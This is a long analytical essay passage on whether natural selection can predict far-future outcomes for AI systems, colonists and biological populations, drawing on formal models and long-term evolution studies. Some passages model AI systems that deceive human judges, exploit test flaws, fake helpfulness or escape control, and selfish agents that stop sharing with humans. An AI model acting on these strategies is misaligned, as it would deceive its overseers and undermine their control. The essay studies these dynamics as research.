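Below that limit, A spreads until its share of the population levels off at ((1 + s)(1 − u) − 1) / s. With a 1% advantage, that share is about 90% if one copy in a thousand changes type, and about half if five in a thousand do. If 1% of copies change type, A disappears, even though each A still leaves more copies than each B.

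Bostrom's forecast needs a similar calculation. Suppose that a mind leaves copies in proportion to the hours it works. If music takes up 20 hours in 100, a joyless mind leaves 25% more copies than a musical one, and it loses that whole advantage only if at least 20% of its copies take up music again. If music takes up one hour in 100, 1% is enough to erase the advantage. In this simple case, the limit on u is the share of time that music takes up, so small pleasures would be much harder for selection to eliminate than large ones.

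The size of u for future minds is an open question. Software can copy itself exactly, which would make u zero. But Harris points out that an advanced AI may design successors that have little in common with it after a single generation. This is a problem for the idea that agents gain by not caring what their descendants value, because the descendants may not share that indifference.

Errors can also change which type wins. Biologists often picture possible designs as points on a map, with the height of the land showing fitness. A tall, narrow peak is a design that does very well if copied exactly and badly if altered. A low, broad hill is a mediocre design that still works after many small changes. For a bell-shaped peak and bell-shaped copying errors, Harris calculates the long-run growth factor of a population on the peak as

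H × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2).

H is the height of the peak, and d is the number of dimensions in which designs can vary. ν (nu) is the variance of the copying errors divided by the square of the peak's width, so a narrower peak has a larger ν.

In two dimensions, a peak of height 1 with ν = 1 has a growth factor of about 0.38, and a hill of height 0.5 with ν = 0.01 has a factor of about 0.45. Only the ratio of these factors affects which population becomes more common, and here the hill's factor is about 1.18 times the peak's. If the two are too far apart for errors to carry agents between them, the ratio of the hill's population to the peak's rises more than fivefold in ten generations. In ten dimensions the difference is much larger, with factors of about 0.30 for the hill and 0.008 for the peak.

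When mutations are frequent, a design that copies itself slowly can outcompete a faster one if its mutated copies still work well. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". It undermines the assumption, common to many of the forecasts, that the design that makes the most copies will become the most common. For example, a star-colonising machine tuned perfectly for speed might lose to one that makes half as many copies but whose altered copies still work.

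### Disasters and circular contests

Fitness also varies over time. Suppose that good and bad generations are equally common. Type A doubles in a good generation and shrinks to 40% of its size in a bad one, while type B grows by 5% in every generation. A shrinks in the long run even though its average multiplier is 1.2 and B's is only 1.05, because a good generation followed by a bad one leaves A with 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, of what it had. After fifty good and fifty bad generations, A is down to about one seventy-thousandth of its original size, and B has grown about 130-fold.

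Growth over many generations therefore depends on the geometric mean, which for A is √0.8, or about 0.89. This holds when a bad generation affects every A at once. If half of the A's did badly in each generation and the other half did well, the type would grow by 20% a generation.

Rare disasters can outweigh a steady advantage. If a type gains 1% per generation on its rivals, but disasters sometimes kill nine-tenths of its members and spare the rivals, it falls behind when the disasters come more often than about once in 230 generations. If a disaster kills every member, the type's earlier growth can't make up for the loss. A forecast about the next million years therefore depends on which types will survive the rarest disasters.

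Some evolutionary contests have no overall winner. Suppose raiders rob traders, traders out-earn fortress builders, and fortress builders outlast raiders. Raiders multiply when traders are common, fortress builders do well when raiders are common, and traders return when fortress builders are common. No type is fittest in general, and the population may cycle indefinitely or settle into a mixture of all three. Someone who has seen only raiders beat traders and fortress builders beat raiders might therefore wrongly conclude that fortress builders are the end state.

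### Harris's tree of programs

Harris built his own model because AI systems that design their successors don't fit the usual assumptions about mutation. DNA mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, while a program may make large, deliberate changes when it designs its successor. He models the possible programs as an infinite tree. Each program has some probability of designing each of its possible successors, and the population never returns to an earlier program.

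In Harris's model, a program's fitness is the amount of computing power humans give its descendants. The model therefore describes a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria for copying or dropping AI systems.

In this model, fitness does not have to rise. In the simplest tree, each program designs exactly one successor, so the whole population consists of the latest program. If each program is worse than the one before, average fitness can fall to zero, and selection can't prevent this because there are no competing programs.

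In more realistic trees, the outcome depends on how well a program's descendants do over the long run, which Harris measures with a "lineage exponent". Suppose one program leaves two copies and each of its descendants leaves one, while another program leaves one copy and each of its descendants leaves 1.5 on average. The first lineage is larger for two generations and smaller in every later one. The lineage exponent is a geometric mean over all future generations, which is 1 for the first lineage and 1.5 for the second. Nobody can calculate it from a program's performance today alone, because it depends on what the program's descendants will be like.

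Harris then shows that average fitness converges to the highest value any program in the tree can reach or approach, provided that fitness has a ceiling and every program has at least some fixed chance, however small, of making a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever makes further locked copies. It isn't enough for every program to have some fixed chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, because average fitness can then still go up and down forever.

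The proof starts, roughly, with any level slightly below the ceiling. Eventually some program exceeds that level and leaves a locked copy, whose line then grows at that rate forever. Programs below the level grow more slowly. Unlocked programs above it keep losing a share of their offspring to the locked lines, which slows their growth. Locked programs above the level therefore outgrow everything else, and since the argument works for any level below the ceiling, average fitness rises to the ceiling.

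This theorem is the best support for an end-state forecast about AI systems, but it has two limits. The tree and the human criteria determine the value that the population converges to, so someone who knows only that fitness will reach its maximum knows nothing about the traits the programs will have. Also, locked copies come to make up almost the whole population, so competition ends with nearly every program making exact copies of itself, which fits poorly with the continuation claim.

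The result fails if fitness has no upper limit. Harris constructs a case in which each new program is so fit that it outcompetes all earlier programs, but most of its offspring have zero fitness. Average fitness grows without limit, but programs that can't reproduce may make up most of the population in every generation.

Harris also splits fitness into a part from real usefulness and a part from deceiving the people who judge the program, and assumes that the two parts add up and that programs pass them on independently. If usefulness can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3, a population whose average fitness approaches 13 must approach the maximum on both. This is close to the model Cowen had asked for, in which people copy the AI systems that please them, and its AI systems end up as useful and as deceptive as they can be. Harris suggests allocating computing power by automated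 tests instead of human judgement. He expects that programs would still exploit flaws in the tests but would gain nothing from deceiving people.

The programs in Harris's model don't communicate, cooperate, merge their code or respond to one another, as he acknowledges. The model therefore can't represent contests in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or a race that leaves everyone worse off.

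### Lo and Zhao's two thresholds

The second formal model includes humans as a separate population. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favour AI systems that benefit people even if people no longer decide which systems may reproduce. This question is closer to an "ecosystem scenario", in which copying depends on an open environment instead of human criteria.

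In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI system in each generation can use all its resources to make copies, or it can give up a fraction c of them to provide a service to humans. They call the second choice "aligned". They point out that helping humans in general isn't enough to make this trait spread. Richer, healthier people may support more AI systems, but the helpful systems' rivals benefit just as much.

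Helpful systems need a reward of their own, and in the model they get it after failures. In each generation, a whole lineage fails at once with probability p, for example because of a flaw in software that all its members share. People then restore a helpful system with probability q, the targeting accuracy, and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − q. Systems may also have some capacity to recover without people, and h is that capacity divided by the human capacity to restore them.

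Helping works like insurance. A lineage that never helps grows faster in normal times, but if people target perfectly and it can't recover alone, the first failure wipes it out. Because growth compounds, selection favours the lineage with the highest geometric mean, and that lineage may help some of the time. If people offer no other rewards, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

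p/c − (1 − p)(1 − q)/(2q − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2q − 1),

or zero if this is negative. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second allows for the unhelpful systems that people restore by mistake, and the third for recovery without human help. The table applies the formula to a 2% chance of failure per generation and a cost of helping of 10%.

| Targeting accuracy (q) | Own recovery relative to human help (h) | Helpful share that selection favours |
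|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

At these values, selection does not favour any helpful behaviour if people's accuracy is below about 85.5%, even in systems that depend on people completely. It also does not favour any once systems can recover on their own about a fifth as well as people can restore them, even if people never make a mistake. The accuracy people need rises as systems get better at recovering on their own, and is about 93% when h is 0.1.

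Both conditions can weaken. Lo and Zhao show that a lineage will switch from helping people to building up its own recovery capacity once that protects it better for the same resources. If the amount of human help is fixed, a growing AI population can also leave too little for each system. Checking which systems deserve help takes people effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, those who skip it do better than those who do it.

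Direct human control also has limits. In one example, people misjudge 10% of systems, and helping reduces a system's copies by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping control by 20%. Helpful systems leave the most copies only if the penalty for being judged unhelpful is between about 12% and 56% of a system's copies. Below that range, openly unhelpful systems leave the most. Above it, fakers leave more than helpful systems, because people sometimes penalize helpful systems by mistake but never penalize fakers.

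Selection can favour some helpfulness without favouring enough for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which people need AI systems to help at least 32% of the time and a larger human population is better at restoring failed systems. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with the same starting point and rules, varying only when the failures happened. In 52% of the runs, helpfulness reached the required level within ten human generations, after which the human population in the model keeps growing. In one run where it didn't, the AI population grew quickly because there were few early failures, the human population began to shrink, and helpfulness fell to zero.

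This result is a problem for the comparison with coffee. Even a forecaster who knew every rule and number in this model could do little better than chance at predicting which of two opposite end states it would reach. To do better, she would have to know when the early failures happen, and an end-state forecast is supposed to work without that kind of detail.

Early results in the model can also differ greatly from the end state. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which people first control AI systems and then stop, with fifty AI generations to each human one. Selection eventually brings the share of helpful AI systems to 48%, 20% and 38%, but during the first human generation without control the share averages at least 87% in every case. The median time to get close to the final share is between 12 and 45 human generations.

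Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts, and the caution is justified. The insurance works because a lineage's members choose independently, so some have helped when the failure comes. If they all made the same choice at the same time, selection would favour always helping or never helping, and copies of a single model may well behave alike. The formula also depends on the length of a generation, because p and c are both measured per generation. A forecaster who treats a generation as three months could therefore get a different answer about the same systems from one who treats it as a year.

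### Two stable populations

A third model, from Chassang's *Interactive Alignment* (2026), addresses the ecosystem scenario directly and assumes that humans have no control left. AI farmers grow either hops or barley and have to trade with one another to make beer. Each farmer can send some of its beer to humans and uses the rest to acquire more farms. Selfish farmers send nothing, so they expand faster and outcompete farmers who share with humans and trade with everyone.

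"Norm enforcers" do better. They share with humans and refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't follow the same rules, including the rule about refusing. A few selfish farmers among many enforcers, or a few enforcers among many selfish farmers, find hardly anyone to trade with and die out, so both populations are stable. If enforcers give away half their beer, selfish farmers take over only once they make up more than a third of all farmers.

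Chassang then considers a finite population in which farmers occasionally change type. Selfish farmers can take over if they reach a third of the population by chance, while enforcers need two-thirds, so in the long run the population is selfish nearly all the time. With 100 farmers, the formula gives enforcers a long-run share of less than one part in a billion billion billion.

In the same model, that end state could take a very long time to arrive. A single selfish farmer among 99 enforcers has about one chance in 270 quadrillion of taking over. If a new one appeared a million times a year, the takeover would take some 270 billion years on average, many times the age of the universe. With these numbers, a forecaster looking a million years ahead should expect whichever type started in the majority to still be in the majority. More frequent changes of type could make the collapse much faster.

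Chassang also ran the game with AI agents built on a language model, each following a short set of written principles that it revised after every round. In each round, 40 of the 100 farms changed hands, and each farm had a 25% chance of having one randomly chosen principle rewritten from scratch. Enforcers kept sharing longer than simple sharers, sending humans about 27% of the beer over 100 rounds, compared with 14%. But by the last twenty rounds, sharing had fallen to about 6% whichever of these rules the farmers began with. Farmers who shared and enforced fully only when others did so averaged 33%, and their sharing also declined. The theory correctly predicted which rules would last longest, but it also predicted that enforcers would be stable, and they weren't under such rapid change.

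### What a forecaster has to add

Some of this theory is mathematically certain. The Price equation holds for every population. If copies are exact and fitnesses are fixed, the fittest type in the population takes over unless chance eliminates it while it is rare. Harris's convergence result and Lo and Zhao's thresholds are also theorems, but they describe models. None of these results contains facts about the far future. Forecasters have to add their own assumptions about it, and each of the main forecasts is vulnerable to errors in those assumptions.

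| Forecast | What the forecaster has to assume | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's race for the stars | Colonies pass on their haste almost unchanged | As lineages near the top speed, further gains become tiny, drift cancels them, and colonists settle for something slower |
| Bostrom's joyless workers | Few copies regain a taste for leisure, and leisure gives no protection in disasters | Minds that enjoy themselves survive as a minority, or even a majority |
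| Hendrycks's selfish AIs | Selfish systems gain copies even while people choose what to copy | People copy useful systems, and deceptive ones where they can't tell the difference |

She also has to assume that conditions stay the same long enough for a type's advantage to add up, and a smaller advantage needs more time. A 1% advantage that lasts 500 generations multiplies a type's odds by about 145, but if the advantage then reverses for another 500, the odds return to where they began.

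Nobody can measure fitness a million years ahead, and it may depend on which other agents exist by then. Evolutionary forecasts about the far future are therefore conditional. If copying is accurate enough, the ranking of types doesn't change with the mix of types in the population, and conditions last, then the type with the highest long-run growth will be the most common.

The condition is easier to accept for some traits than for others. Agents that are common in the far future will have ancestors that were good at getting copied, which is close to true by definition. They will probably also be good at getting the resources that copying requires, since an agent without energy or computing power can't make copies in any environment. Whether they enjoy anything, keep promises or care about humans depends on how much those traits hinder copying, how much protection they offer and how reliably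 agents pass them on. The theory doesn't specify any of these quantities.

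## How well evolution has been predicted where it can be checked

Biologists have long used differences in fitness to explain past evolutionary changes, but few have tried to forecast how a species will evolve. Lässig and Łuksza (2014), in *Can we read the future from a tree?*, attribute this to the enormous range of possible evolutionary changes and the difficulty of testing forecasts.

Some populations evolve fast enough for people to watch, including bacteria in a laboratory, finches on a small island, influenza viruses and an invasive toad. In these cases we can test the claim that competition favours particular traits in a predictable way, by comparing a forecast, or at least a regular pattern, with what happened next.

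### Bacteria in a constant environment

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. Each lives in a flask with a little glucose. Every day someone moves 1% of the culture into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample of each population. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its descendants. The descendants' relative fitness is their growth rate divided by the ancestor's.

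In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. In both, w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The first has a ceiling:

w = 1 + 0.7007 × t / (t + 4431).

However large t becomes, w stays below 1.7007. The second is a power law, which rises more and more slowly but never stops:

w = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.0950.

| Generation | Curve with a ceiling | Power law |
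|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The curves nearly coincide for the first 20,000 generations, so a forecaster with only those data could easily have picked the wrong one. They are far apart at a million generations, which the experiment would reach after about 415 years.

Wiser and his colleagues fitted both curves to only the early part of the data, such as the first 20,000 generations, and compared the predictions with the rest. The curve with a ceiling was always too low, while the power law predicted the later fitness accurately. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) extended the test to generation 60,000, 10,000 generations beyond the data behind the curves. It used more than 1,100 new contests with bacteria from the nine populations that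 could still be measured in the standard way. Fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, compared with predictions of 3.9% from the power law and 1.3% from the curve with a ceiling.

The power law was therefore also too low, by a barely statistically significant margin, but it was much closer. A later reanalysis of the 50,000-generation data, *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, also narrowly favours the power law, which accounts for 70.1% of the variation in the measurements, compared with 68.2% for the curve with a ceiling. The newer contests are stronger evidence against a ceiling of 1.70, but they don't rule out a higher one.

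Wiser and his colleagues also derived the forecast's power law from a model of the mechanism, in which lineages with different helpful mutations compete and each new mutation helps less when the cell is already fit. The model implied that populations with unusually high mutation rates would gain fitness faster, and they did.

This is probably the best long-run forecast in evolutionary biology, but it has two features that a forecast about the far future would lack. The experimenters keep the temperature, food and daily routine the same, and they predicted fitness itself. Someone could know that fitness will be 1.72 at generation 60,000 without knowing what the bacteria will look like or eat.

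### One population in twelve

The flasks contain a second possible food, citrate, added because it binds iron. Many bacteria can live on citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't move it into the cell when oxygen is present. For about 31,000 generations, or about fifteen years, none of the twelve populations used it. Then cells in one population began to grow on it, and that population became several times larger.

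Lenski had founded the populations partly to find out how much evolution depends on accidents of history, which is the subject of Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*. The evolution of the citrate eaters depended on several such accidents. According to Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, the trait arose when the duplication of a stretch of DNA switched on a transport gene that had been silent. The duplication was useful at least partly because the same lineage already had a mutation that helped it use acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose. Timing mattered too, because big improvements in the use of glucose were common early in the experiment, and a lineage that was only slightly better off with citrate would probably have lost to a lineage that had one. By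 generation 31,000 those improvements had become rarer.

None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability by generation 70,000. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018), Leon, D'Alton and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear why the ability took so long to evolve and why it evolved only once.

The twelve populations went through about 800,000 generations in total without citrate use, and the trait arose once. That single event is too little evidence for a precise forecast. If the chance were the same in every generation, a new population would have about a 71% chance of evolving the trait within a million generations, but the usual 95% range for the rate puts that chance anywhere between 3% and almost 100%. The chance also varied between generations, since it depended on earlier mutations. Even with twelve replicate populations, we can say little about how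 often citrate use will evolve, and nobody looking at the flasks in 1988 could have said which population would evolve it.

The new food also disrupted the steady rise in fitness. Blount and colleagues started twelve populations of citrate eaters in flasks with citrate and no glucose, and let them evolve for 2,500 generations. The populations generally grew faster than before. But when the researchers tested individual strains, two were substantially less fit than their ancestors in the medium in which they had evolved, and many cells were dying.

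Yeast experiments point to a similar division. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* reports that once helpful mutations survive the early stage, when chance could eliminate them, they often spread at almost exactly the rate that old theory predicts. Chance still plays a large part in which mutations arise. The formula for how a small advantage spreads therefore works in living cells, provided the forecaster already knows which type has the advantage.

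### Finches and rainfall

Outside the laboratory, the environment varies. Since 1973 the biologists Peter and Rosemary Grant have measured two species of Darwin's finches, the medium ground finch and the cactus finch, on the small Galápagos island of Daphne Major. They reported the results up to 2001 in *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches* (Grant and Grant, 2002). Droughts change which seeds are available, and birds with beaks suited to those seeds survive better.

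The Grants could predict the next generation well. The forecast is the strength of selection multiplied by heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on. If the survivors' beaks average 0.5 standard deviations larger than those of all the birds before the drought, and heritability is 0.8, the next generation's beaks should be 0.4 standard deviations larger. In ten cases of strong selection on beaks, the correlation between the predicted and the observed change was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

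The Grants could not have predicted the state of either of the two finch species they studied after thirty years. In the medium ground finch, body size and beak size fell, then rose sharply, then fell again more slowly, and selection favoured large and small birds equally often. If the Grants had stopped after ten years, they would have found that only that species' beak size differed from the start, and they would have missed an abrupt change in its beak shape in the mid-1980s.

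The cactus finch is a harder case for forecasters because selection on it didn't reverse. Selection repeatedly favoured large bodies and never small beaks, yet the birds became smaller and their beaks blunter. In 1983, an extremely wet El Niño year, vines grew over the cactus bushes that the cactus finches fed on. Many of the birds starved, especially females, who rank below males. By 1987 male cactus finches far outnumbered females, and two of the 115 female medium ground finches bred with cactus finch males. All of their offspring later bred with cactus finches, because the birds largely choose mates by their father's song. As such hybrids accumulated, beaks in the cactus finch population became more varied and, on average, less pointed.

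Over the thirty years, selection on cactus finches (the first term of the Price equation) and the difference between offspring and parents (the second term) pushed in opposite directions. A forecaster who had known the direction of selection throughout would have got the direction of evolution wrong.

*Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution* reports that, over the long run, past beak measurements in the medium ground finch account for only about 14% of the variation in later ones. This is mainly because biologists can't forecast the droughts that determine which seeds are available, although they understand quite well how seeds select for beaks.

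Short-run selection also can't continue indefinitely. If beaks grew by a tenth of a standard deviation in every generation, they would be 100 standard deviations larger after 1,000 generations, or about 4,500 years, and no such bird could live. So anyone projecting today's selection far into the future has to expect it to stop or reverse at some point, but can't tell from the measurement when.

### Influenza a year ahead

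People most need forecasts for influenza, because manufacturers have to update vaccines as the virus changes. Researchers try to predict which clades (groups of strains that share an ancestor) will grow.

Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published one such model in 2014. It scores a strain higher for changes in the parts of the virus that antibodies recognise and slightly lower for changes elsewhere, which are usually harmful. According to *The effects of a deleterious mutation load*, the model predicted clade growth with 93% accuracy and clade decline with 76% accuracy.

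*Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees* (Neher, Russell and Shraiman, 2014) describes another method, which requires no knowledge of antibodies. It scores each recent strain by how much branching surrounds it on the strains' family tree, on the assumption that fit strains leave many close relatives. The highest-scoring strain tends to be close to the ancestor of future populations, and the method did about as well as Łuksza and Lässig's.

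*Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* tested that score on 4,402 virus sequences from 2003 to 2019 and found that it seems to contain no information about whether a particular mutation will take over. The earlier success was measured differently, by the genetic distance between the chosen strain and the future population. A forecaster can do well on that measure by choosing a strain that resembles next year's viruses overall, even if she can't tell which new mutations will last.

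Newer work may narrow the gap. Rodríguez-Horta and Barton (2026), in *Sequence-structured fitness landscapes predict influenza evolution*, report simulations that predicted the future mix of strains and which mutations would take over or disappear. The simulations did better than models without selection and models that extend each strain's growth. The paper is a new preprint that other groups have yet to test.

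All of these forecasts cover short periods. *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* (Meijers, Ruchnewitz and colleagues, 2024) predicts the shares of viral clades up to one year ahead. A year is many generations for a virus, roughly a hundred rounds of infection, but each forecast starts from fresh data, including virus sequences from around the world, case counts and laboratory measurements of how well antibodies recognise each strain. The far-future forecasts start from no data about the competitors.

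### Toads at the front

The closest biological parallel to Hanson's race for the stars is the spread of the cane toad, which people brought to Australia in 1935 and which has been moving across the tropical north since. Over 80 years the toads' rate of advance rose from about 15 to 60 kilometres a year, according to *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016). If the rate rose steadily, they covered about 3,000 kilometres in that time, compared with 1,200 at a constant 15 kilometres a year.

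Mathematical models give a reason to expect this. The toads at the front are there because they, or their parents, moved farther than the rest. They breed with each other, so their offspring inherit fast movement from both parents, and the fastest offspring form the next front. Biologists call this spatial sorting. It doesn't require fast toads to have more offspring in total, although those that reach empty land first may have more.

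For *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* (2006), Phillips, Brown and colleagues waited at a place the toads had not yet reached, then measured the legs of every toad they met during the ten months in which the invasion front passed. The first toads to arrive had longer legs for their size than later ones, as The Irish Times reported in *Toxic toads spread faster in Australia*. The researchers had also predicted that legs would be longest in newly settled areas. In Queensland, they found that relative leg length was greatest in new arrivals and declined over the following 60 years.

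Hudson and colleagues report that the offspring of toads at the front inherit their faster dispersal, and *The accelerating anuran* found that differences in movement persist in toads raised in captivity under the same conditions. This suggests that the front toads' speed is not just a result of land that suits them. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* reports that laboratory experiments have confirmed the models' prediction, while evidence from the wild has mostly been less direct. Theory predicted the direction of change at a frontier, and that prediction has held up in several kinds of test.

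The exact trait was harder to predict. Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues (2010) found, in *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, that cane toads from the invasion front have more endurance than toads from long-settled areas but don't sprint faster. They cover more ground because they move more often, travel farther each time and keep to straighter paths. Someone in 1935 could have correctly predicted that the toads would evolve to travel faster, but would probably have been wrong to expect faster hopping.

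The toads support Hanson's main point, that a frontier selects for whatever keeps a lineage at the frontier. They give less support to his further point that colonists who fall behind will keep their ancestors' haste, because the toads' long legs shrank within 60 years of the front's passing. Toads breed in a year or two, so this took a few dozen generations, and star colonies might change more slowly or copy themselves more exactly. Still, this is the one frontier that biologists have watched closely, and it suggests that frontier traits can fade once the front has moved on. Most of Hanson's colonised universe lies behind the front. The toad studies have no bearing on his claim that colonists would give up almost all their growth for speed.

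### Will large families inherit the future?

Researchers disagree about how selection on human fertility will affect future population, and nobody knows the outcome yet. In 2019 Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued that because people partly inherit their tendency to have many or few children, those from large families will make up more of each generation, and future population will be higher than it would otherwise be. In 2022 Samuel Arenberg and his colleagues replied that transmission of this tendency from parents to children is not enough to make a population grow in the long run.

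A simple example shows how both can have a point. Suppose that most couples have 1.6 children on average, so each generation of the majority is 0.8 times the size of the last. A minority has 2.5 children per couple and marries within the group, and children who leave it behave like the majority. The minority's growth factor per generation is then

2.5 × (share of children who stay) / 2.

If 90% of the minority's children stay, the minority grows by a factor of about 1.13 each generation and eventually makes up about 72% of a growing population. If only 75% stay, the factor is about 0.94. The minority still does better than the majority, but it settles at about 31% of a population that shrinks by 6% each generation. Fertility passes from parents to children in both cases. Children who leave have the same effect here as copying errors in the earlier examples, and a modest change in how many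 leave determines whether the population grows or dies out.

Selection can therefore raise the share of people from large families while the population shrinks. Predicting the population's size requires knowing how many children the most fertile groups will have and how many of those children will stay in the group. Both could change with schooling, housing costs or religious belief.

Hanson has applied similar reasoning to whole cultures. In an essay on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that selection on culture has become weak in rich and peaceful societies, so their norms drift away from those that would help them last. He thinks our civilisation might fall and give way to "insular fertile subcultures like the Amish", a religious community in North America. Later civilisations might also rise and fall several times.

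In the same essay, Hanson also predicts that capitalism, as the strongest selective force at present, will eventually reshape the rest of culture, and he hopes that company-owned AI systems will speed this up. A future run by firms and their software would look very different from one full of farming communities. Hanson can reconcile the two forecasts by treating one as a temporary stage and the other as the end state, but readers can't tell how long that stage will last, or whether it will come at all, without knowing the relative strength of the two forces.

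The forecast about fertile groups is also less certain because a growing group changes its own environment, whereas the finches had to cope with changes in the weather. A group of half a million that doubled every 25 years would pass eight billion in about 350 years. Long before then, it would run out of cheap farmland and gain a great deal of political power, and its members could hardly stay separate from everyone else. These changes would remove some of the conditions that might have kept its families large.

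### Which cases the far-future forecasts resemble

The most successful forecast among these cases was of fitness in a constant environment. The equivalent forecast for the far future is that common agents will be good at getting copied, which is nearly a truism, and few people would change a decision because of it. The forecasts that might change a decision are about particular traits.

Hanson's prediction of haste at the frontier has the best support, because fast travel is almost the same as staying at the front. It should also hold through most surprises. If colonists invent a new engine, the lineages that travel fastest with it will replace the old leaders, so the leaders will still be fast. But the prediction covers only the front, and the toads are a reason to doubt that it extends to the regions behind.

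The first part of Bostrom's forecast is that competition among software minds that must pay for their own copies will plausibly favour minds that produce more for each unit of computing power. This resembles the prediction that toads at the front will travel farther. The second part, whether those minds will be joyless, depends on how they become productive. They might work without pleasure, take pleasure in the work, or need some play to stay inventive. We can't predict which from the general principle, just as we couldn't predict from it whether the toads would gain endurance or hopping speed.

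Hendrycks's case of selfish AIs is more like the finches and influenza, because which AI systems do well depends on customers, laws and rival firms, all of which can change within a few years. Influenza forecasters deal with a similar problem by measuring the strains now in circulation and forecasting only a year ahead. Researchers could do something like this for AI agents, and some have begun experiments with them, but a short-term forecast updated every year is different from a prediction about who will control the future.

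Forecasters of the far future also have to account for innovations like the use of citrate, which alone made a population several times larger and changed how it evolved from then on. Many such innovations would arise over a million years, and some might reverse the advantage that a forecast relies on.

The successful forecasts are also limited in length. Wiser and his colleagues used the first 20,000 generations of bacterial evolution to predict the next 30,000, so their forecast ran one and a half times as long as the data behind it. At that ratio, a million-year forecast would require about 670,000 years of data on the competitors, in an environment that stayed the same throughout.

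## Whether competition will continue, and how bad its results would be

The bacteria in Lenski's long-term evolution experiment keep competing because researchers move them into a fresh flask every day. Nothing similar guarantees that software minds or colonies around other stars will compete for a million years. If they do, the winners may live well, in which case even a correct forecast of selection would give no reason to prevent it.

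### Three things that could stop competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The direction could be good or bad. The definition excludes firms competing for customers under rules people deliberately set, and compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied.

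Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies could support more people and tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were also more malnourished and had more disease. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although most people would probably have voted against it if they could have.

According to Assadi, any of three conditions could stop such a process. A world government could ban practices that help in competition but have results nobody wants. Strong multilateral coordination, meaning agreements that many independent parties keep, could do the same without a single ruler. With a strong defensive advantage, a group could ignore its rivals because they would be unable to take what it has. If all three are missing, Assadi sees no way to avoid an evolutionary future, so

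P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

If each of these probabilities is 60%, the lower bound is about 22%. If there is also a 20% chance that humanity first goes extinct or loses control to AI, the bound falls to about 17%.

Assadi concludes that we can be very confident that humanity will choose its future only if we are very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. Moderate confidence in each condition can be enough. If each has an 80% chance of holding, even when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is only 0.8%, which is the minimum chance that humanity won't choose its future. But the failures are probably correlated. If future technology makes deception easier than detection, countries will find it hard to trust either a world government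 or a treaty. With a 20% chance that there is no world government, a 50% chance that coordination then fails too, and a 60% chance that defence doesn't help either, the minimum rises to 6%.

The evidence for each condition is mixed. No state has ever ruled the whole world, but life went from single cells to animals to ant colonies, and people went from small bands to cities, empires and superpowers, which might suggest that a world government comes next. It could come from a source that nobody expects. In the year 600, someone predicting who would rule the Middle East and North Africa would have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

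Conquest could also follow a burst of growth in one country. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. If a country starting at 15% outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did (about 17), it would reach about 75%.

Coordination sometimes works without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for their starting spots and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Coordination is harder for rival powers. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and that country receives 60% of the disputed land without fighting. The land makes it stronger, so it can later demand more,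 and the other country knows this in advance.

Treaty-enforcing robots might help if both sides could trust them. In a 2015 programming contest about nuclear inspections, the winner wrote harmless-looking code that could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real weapon.

The best precedent for defence may be the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. The hunter-gatherers there could keep their way of life until farming peoples had ships that could reach the islands. Distances in space might protect a civilisation in the same way. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach, but a civilisation that relied on this would have to keep its aims until then.

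Competition may look weaker today than it will be later. People are far richer than survival requires, so they can keep customs that put them at a disadvantage. Technology also changes so fast that no way of organising society has time to displace the rest. Assadi points out that both conditions could end. If growth stops and population catches up with wealth, the spare wealth will disappear, and if technology stops changing, selection will have time to work.

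### How long a halt could last

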